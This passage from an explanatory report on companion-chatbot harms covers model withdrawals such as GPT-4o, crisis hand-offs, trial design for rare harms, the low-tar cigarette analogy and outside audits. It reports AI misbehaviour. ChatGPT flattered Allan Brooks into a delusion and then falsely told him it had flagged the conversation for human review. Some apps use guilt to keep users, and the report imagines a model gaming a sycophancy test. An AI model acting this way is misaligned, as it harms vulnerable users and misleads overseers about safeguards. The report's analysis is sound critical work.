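A California bill, AB 1988, would go further. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, written while the bill was in a Senate committee, says that a companion chatbot would have to stop responding after repeated expressions of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the case. This would bring in a person, but the user could get no reply while waiting.

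The wait could be long. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal planning or intent, cited earlier, a service with a million weekly users would see about 214 cases a day. If each needed one ten-minute review, moderators would have about 36 hours of work a day, much of it at night. A safer version would pause ordinary companion chat, keep crisis help available and set a maximum waiting time.

### What happened when Replika and OpenAI withdrew features and models

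In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", and cites a study that found signs of depression and trauma. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals.

OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a general assistant, on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it restored GPT-4o for paying users. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also promised substantial notice before any future removal.

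*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Demands for rights or a say in the decision appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of other posts. The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have caused some of the anger.

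OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave individual subscribers 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. According to OpenAI's help page, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

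The notice did not prevent a second protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 12% called for a fairer transition and only 1% called for compensation or similar redress. An AI model classified the posts, and checks on its accuracy are incomplete.

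Both studies looked only at people who used a protest hashtag (6,270 accounts in Wu's study and 381 in Lai's), so they leave out anyone who was relieved to lose the model or hardly noticed. They also can't show how many users suffered or for how long.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit forums on chatbots and AI relationships. People who thought they could get their companion back often tried repeatedly to repair it, while those who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect and move on. OpenAI's reversal in August may therefore have made the February retirement harder for users by showing them that protest could bring the model back.

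The researchers also report that people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. This finding is less certain, because their table lists repeated repair attempts as a common response to those endings too.

OpenAI may have been right to withdraw GPT-4o, even if it did so badly. The model had a record of sycophancy, and Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

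### How far the comparison with opioid tapering holds

People who take opioids every day for a long time become physically dependent on them. If a doctor suddenly stops the prescription, patients face withdrawal and perhaps the return of severe pain, and some turn to street drugs of unknown strength. Doctors therefore usually taper the dose, lowering it in steps.

The comparison holds for displacement, because ending the supply does not end the need, and the supplier may not see what happens next. After February, OpenAI would see no use of GPT-4o in ordinary chats, but some people had already moved their companions elsewhere. One user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini. The comparison also holds for responsibility, because a company that encouraged people to rely on its product should help them when it takes the product away.

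The comparison with stopping opioids does not extend to the physical danger. Losing a chatbot can cause real grief, but not opioid withdrawal. A patient who stops opioids also loses tolerance, so returning to the old dose can be fatal, and returning to a chatbot carries no equivalent risk. A company can also offer a close substitute immediately, as OpenAI tried to do by adding a "Friendly" style to its newer models.

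Gradual withdrawal isn't always safer, either. It makes sense when the product is tolerable and the main danger is losing it suddenly. But if a model is giving people dangerous advice, the company should remove it immediately, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update in April 2025, because every extra week causes more harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had deliberately designed an ending for its users, so there is no gradual withdrawal to compare with a sudden one.

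### A checklist for exits

1. **One-step exit.** A visible button ends the chat at once. Deleting an account takes no more effort than opening one, apart from a single neutral confirmation.

2. **No appeal to guilt.** The assistant never claims to need the user or to suffer when they leave. The same rule should ban teasers, which kept people in the experiment longer than guilt did.

3. **Hand-off to a person.** The assistant stays with someone in crisis until a person answers, and no automatic rule closes the chat before then.

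4. **Notice before withdrawal.** The company announces a final date and keeps to it. Three months would be a reasonable starting point for a model that people use every day, with the old and new versions available side by side so that users can move their work and get used to the change. A dangerous fault justifies immediate removal, with an explanation and a route to support.

5. **Export of data.** Users can download their chats, saved memories and character settings in a form that other services can read. This stops a company from using someone's history to keep them. It may also prolong an attachment, as it did for one user who kept loading old conversations into new versions of a companion and called the result a "cyclical sequence of pain". The company should still offer the download, with an equally easy option to delete everything.

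## Testing whether total harm falls, and who should do the testing

A developer that adds reminders, limits or easier exits still has to find out whether people are better off. Its records show what users do inside the product, but total harm also depends on how many people use it and what they do elsewhere. An ordinary trial can measure common harms such as lost sleep, but measuring rare harms such as suicidal crises requires hundreds of thousands of participants. Few organisations other than the developers can reach that many users, and the developers have a commercial interest in the result.

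### A trial of a night-time limit

Suppose an assistant pauses casual chat at 11 p.m. unless the user picks another time. The developer could test this limit in six steps:

1. Name the harm and its route. The harm here is lost sleep, and the suspected route is that late chats keep people awake. The developer should measure both, because late chats might fall without anyone sleeping longer. A workshop report, Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, likewise stresses the difference between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that produce them.

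2. Choose an outcome that matters to the user, such as hours of sleep recorded by a watch or a diary. Clicks on "Pause" are a poor substitute, because someone can click and then open another app. So are satisfaction ratings, which misled OpenAI about its sycophantic update.

3. Randomise people, not conversations. Chance should decide who gets the limit, and each person should keep the same version throughout. The developer should then compare everyone assigned to the limit with everyone assigned to go without it, including people who turned it off. Otherwise the result could reflect who keeps limits, as in some of the gambling studies.

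4. Follow people outside the product. Suppose late use of the assistant falls by 30 minutes a night, but people spend 12 more minutes on another chatbot and 10 more watching videos. That leaves at most 8 minutes for extra sleep, although the company's records show a saving of 30. Researchers must also keep in touch with people who quit. If 100 of 1,000 users are in distress and 50 of those 100 leave, the share in distress among the remaining users falls from 10% to about 5%, though nobody feels better.

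5. Examine the heaviest users separately. The developer should identify them by their use in the month before the trial, because the limit itself changes use afterwards. An average could hide harm to isolated people who lose their only company at 11 p.m.

6. Set a stopping rule beforehand. If a developer checks the results five times and stops at the first "significant" one, a feature that does nothing has about a 14% chance of producing such a result, instead of 5%. The plan should fix the number of checks, adjust the threshold for them, and state how much harm would end the trial early. Someone outside the product team should make that decision. TikTok allegedly had a rule that protected engagement instead, under which it would reconsider its teenage time limit if use fell too far.

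Some developers have stopped without a formal trial. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes two friends who built a chatbot for entertainment, noticed that many of its users were suffering, and shut it down. A large company with investors and thousands of staff would find it harder to do the same, which is a good reason to agree on the rule for stopping before anyone knows the trial's result.

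### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

To plan a trial, a developer needs to know how common the harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave these estimates for ChatGPT:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
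| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people fall into more than one group. The estimates depend on what people write and how well software recognises it. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

OpenAI also reported the 65 to 80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses mentioned earlier. That figure describes what ChatGPT wrote, and doesn't show that fewer users reached a crisis or that those who did fared better. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even the quality of a reply is hard to judge.

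### Why rare harms need very large trials

Suppose a developer hopes that a new feature will cut the share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%. Let *p*₁ be the rate without the feature and *p*₂ the rate with it. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if the feature does nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these rates:

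*n* = 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001199) / 0.0003² ≈ 235,000

In groups of that size, about 353 people would show signs without the feature and 282 with it, so the trial's result would depend on a difference of about 70 people. Of the 981 people who completed the OpenAI and MIT trial, one or two would probably show signs.

| Rate without the feature | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 5% fall |
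|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| 1.5% | 23,000 | 402,000 |
| 0.15% | 235,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.001% | 35 million | 612 million |

The last row might apply to deaths. Detecting a 5% fall would require more than 1.2 billion people in total, which is roughly everyone who uses ChatGPT, so a trial will never show whether a modest feature such as a break reminder prevents deaths.

Detection errors mean the trial needs even more people. With the hypothetical classifier described earlier, which catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would need about 2.4 million people per group. If trained reviewers could reliably discard the false alarms, about 261,000 per group would be enough, but the reviewers would have to read the conversations of nearly 6,000 people. Participants should agree to this review in advance.

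A longer trial can be smaller, because more people have a crisis in three months than in one week. If 1% of users show signs of a crisis at least once during the trial, about 35,000 per group would be enough to detect a 20% fall. A developer could also recruit only heavy users. If their rate were ten times the average, the trial would need 23,000 per group, though the result might not apply to other users.

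### Earlier indicators and how they can mislead

A trial could instead measure something more common that tends to come before serious harm, such as lost sleep, cancelled plans or increasingly frequent visits. If 15% of users regularly lose sleep over the assistant, a trial with 2,000 people per group could detect a 20% fall.

Complaints can give even earlier warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received a rush of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A company can't learn from such emails how common a problem is, but it can use them to decide what to start measuring.

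An indicator can improve while the harm stays the same. For example, if alerts to parents make teenagers stop mentioning suicide, the share of users with detectable signs will fall even if just as many are in danger. The developer can guard against this by confidentially surveying a random sample of users. It should also check whether past improvements in the indicator reduced serious harm, because an indicator can predict harm without causing it.

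### What happened with low-tar cigarettes

Tar was once a promising early indicator. After research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, American manufacturers added filters to their cigarettes and made other design changes. The tar measured by smoking machines fell by more than 60% over about 50 years, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001). Public-health authorities had encouraged the reduction, reasoning that less tar should mean less cancer.

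The smoking machine took one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, told cigarette manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine figures from this test. The FTC explained in the Federal Register (2008) that it wanted a uniform way to compare brands and did not intend the machine to imitate a person.

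Smokers wanted nicotine, so they compensated for weaker smoke by taking bigger or more frequent puffs or smoking more cigarettes. Many filters also had small holes that let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. The National Cancer Institute concluded that manufacturers had designed cigarettes to give low readings in the machine and a full dose to the smoker. Brands that actually delivered less nicotine had lost customers.

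A Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, compared the nicotine figures on cigarette packets with smokers' intake. According to the packets, men who smoked the weakest cigarettes should have taken in about 9% as much nicotine as men who smoked the strongest. Their urine actually contained 53% as much cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

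Manufacturers sold these brands as "Light" and aimed them at smokers who were thinking of quitting. Some smokers who might otherwise have quit switched instead, so a product that was no safer per cigarette could increase total harm. An expert panel eventually found that five decades of changes in cigarette design had brought no public-health benefit. Early studies had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes, but lung cancer death rates kept rising, until 1990 among white American men and for longer among women.

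The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 42 years after issuing it. The four main American manufacturers objected that a uniform test served the public and that dropping it would confuse people. A uniform test is useful only if it measures what reaches the user.

An AI company could make a similar mistake without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it trains a model to score well on a sycophancy test of single questions. The score improves, but the model still flatters people 50 messages into a conversation, just as the cigarette still delivered tar to smokers who puffed harder. The company then advertises its wellbeing safeguards, and a mother who was about to delete the app from her son's phone decides to keep it. Researchers found the problem with cigarettes by testing smokers' bodies. The equivalent for an assistant is to measure what happens to its users.

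Government involvement did not prevent the low-tar mistake. The FTC specified the test and let companies advertise the results, which made the figures seem more reliable than they were. An outside tester who repeats a bad test will get the same misleading result as the company.

### Allan Brooks and the gap between detecting and acting

A company can also have a good measurement and fail to use it. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange lasted more than 300 hours and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He escaped the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

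Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole record with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI received an alert during the conversation. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

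When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. It told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a review. Brooks then wrote to the support team and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and the next gave general advice about AI errors.

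OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Brooks's experience is a single case, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show where a safeguard can fail after software has recognised a problem.

The benefit of a detection system depends on every stage after the alarm:

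reduction in harm = share detected × share acted on × share of harm the action prevents

If a classifier detects 90% of dangerous conversations, the company acts on half of those, and the action prevents 40% of the harm, then total harm falls by 18%. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would increase the reduction to only about 20%. Acting on every detected case would double it to 36%.

A developer should record how many messages pass between the first flag and a change in the assistant's behaviour. It can also run a drill in which a tester plays a user who is becoming delusional and measures how long the developer takes to respond. The drill should include an email to the support team.

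OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases. Even an unreliable alarm justifies having the assistant stop praising the user's theory or suggest a fresh chat, as Adler recommends. Giving out a helpline number is also easy, but it may not be enough. Stanford researchers who studied chat logs found that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and they suggested having crisis responders review flagged conversations.

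### The companies' case for testing themselves

AI companies can reasonably reply that they are best placed to test their products. They hold the usage records, and only they can randomly assign a feature among the 470,000 people that the calculation above requires. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, backed by human review. An outside researcher who finds a dangerous fault must persuade the company to fix it, while an employee may be able to switch the feature off that day. Wider access to conversations would also expose users' secrets to more people.

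These are good reasons for companies to run the trials, but not for letting a company choose which outcome to measure, analyse the data and decide alone what to publish. A feature that reduces harm by reducing use costs the company money. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, expects companies to be more willing to publish findings that make them look good. A researcher who had tested several chatbots told 404 Media that OpenAI and Anthropic had put real effort into reducing these harms, but that not every lab makes time for such work under aggressive release schedules.

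Companies sometimes publish bad news. Anthropic did so with its study of permission requests, though the results also helped it promote auto mode. It would be harder for Anthropic to publish a finding that Claude users slept better after switching to a rival.

*AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), an August report from Virginia's legislative commission on technology, found that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing. It also found little population-level evidence that could show whether particular design features cause emotional harm. It argued that voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media, and recommended laws requiring companies to disclose more.

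### Access to data and outside audits in 2026

Regulators can require companies to disclose some information. In late 2025 the FTC ordered Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to explain how they test for negative effects after release and how they support their safety claims, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*. California's *SB 243* requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods and requires a state office to publish data from the companies' reports.

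Users can also donate their own records, as Brooks did. They don't need the company's permission, and the records can show in detail how a conversation went wrong. But people who come forward after a disaster are not a random sample, so researchers can't use their logs to estimate how often harm occurs or to test whether a new feature reduces it.

Outside audits can examine the product without private data. The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University, tested four major chatbot products, including ChatGPT, against the harms listed in a proposed Canadian law. The researchers tested the applications the public uses, not just the underlying models, which matters because a product's memory, filters and standing instructions can change its answers. Such an audit can find dangerous replies, but it can't determine whether real users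 lose sleep or move to another app.

California's SB 1119 will require audits of companion chatbots that are open to children. Most of its safety duties start in July 2027. The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. A company that relies entirely on public benchmarks must explain why. This is a sensible precaution, because benchmarks can understate harm in real use, as smoking machines did for light cigarettes. An independent auditor then checks compliance, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

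Checking that a company complies with the law doesn't show whether children are better off. For example, the law sets a default limit of two hours a day across all the companion chatbots a company controls. An auditor could confirm that the limit works even if teenagers who reach it switch to another company's chatbot. The law also requires companies to test, every two years, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. A trial that followed the same families across products would show whether children switch and whether they are better off overall.

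The results will also be hard for outsiders to see. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have let qualified researchers read the audit reports under confidentiality agreements. The official summary of the signed law mentions no such access. According to the summary, the state's attorney general can obtain a report for cause, and that report stays confidential.

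Business groups had objected to sharing the reports. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) argued in April that audits could expose sensitive business information and that the market for AI audits was not yet sufficient. The first concern is a reason to remove trade secrets from a report, but not to withhold results such as whether a company's time limit helped children sleep. The second is a fair reason to phase in the requirement, because a rushed auditor may do only a superficial check.

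| Approach | Example from 2026 | Strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Anthropic's study of permission requests | The company can randomise large numbers of users and act at once | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
| Independent access to data | Researcher access in the earlier version of SB 1119 | Researchers can check the company's analysis and look for harms it ignored | It needs privacy safeguards and usually a legal right to the data |
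| Outside audit | The Media Ecosystem Observatory's test of four products | Auditors can test the product that the public uses | Auditors rarely see what happens to users |

The three approaches work best together. For the night-time limit, the company would randomly assign the feature and supply usage figures under coded identities. University researchers would agree the outcome, sample size and stopping rule with the company and publish them before the trial began. They would collect the sleep records and the data on other apps themselves, without reading any chats, and would be free to publish whatever they found. An auditor would later check the live product with test users the company could not recognise.

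The company should still withdraw a dangerous feature immediately, but it can wait for the researchers' results before making safety claims in its advertising. Until a trial has measured sleep, for example, the company can truthfully advertise that its assistant pauses at 11 p.m., but not that it helps people sleep.
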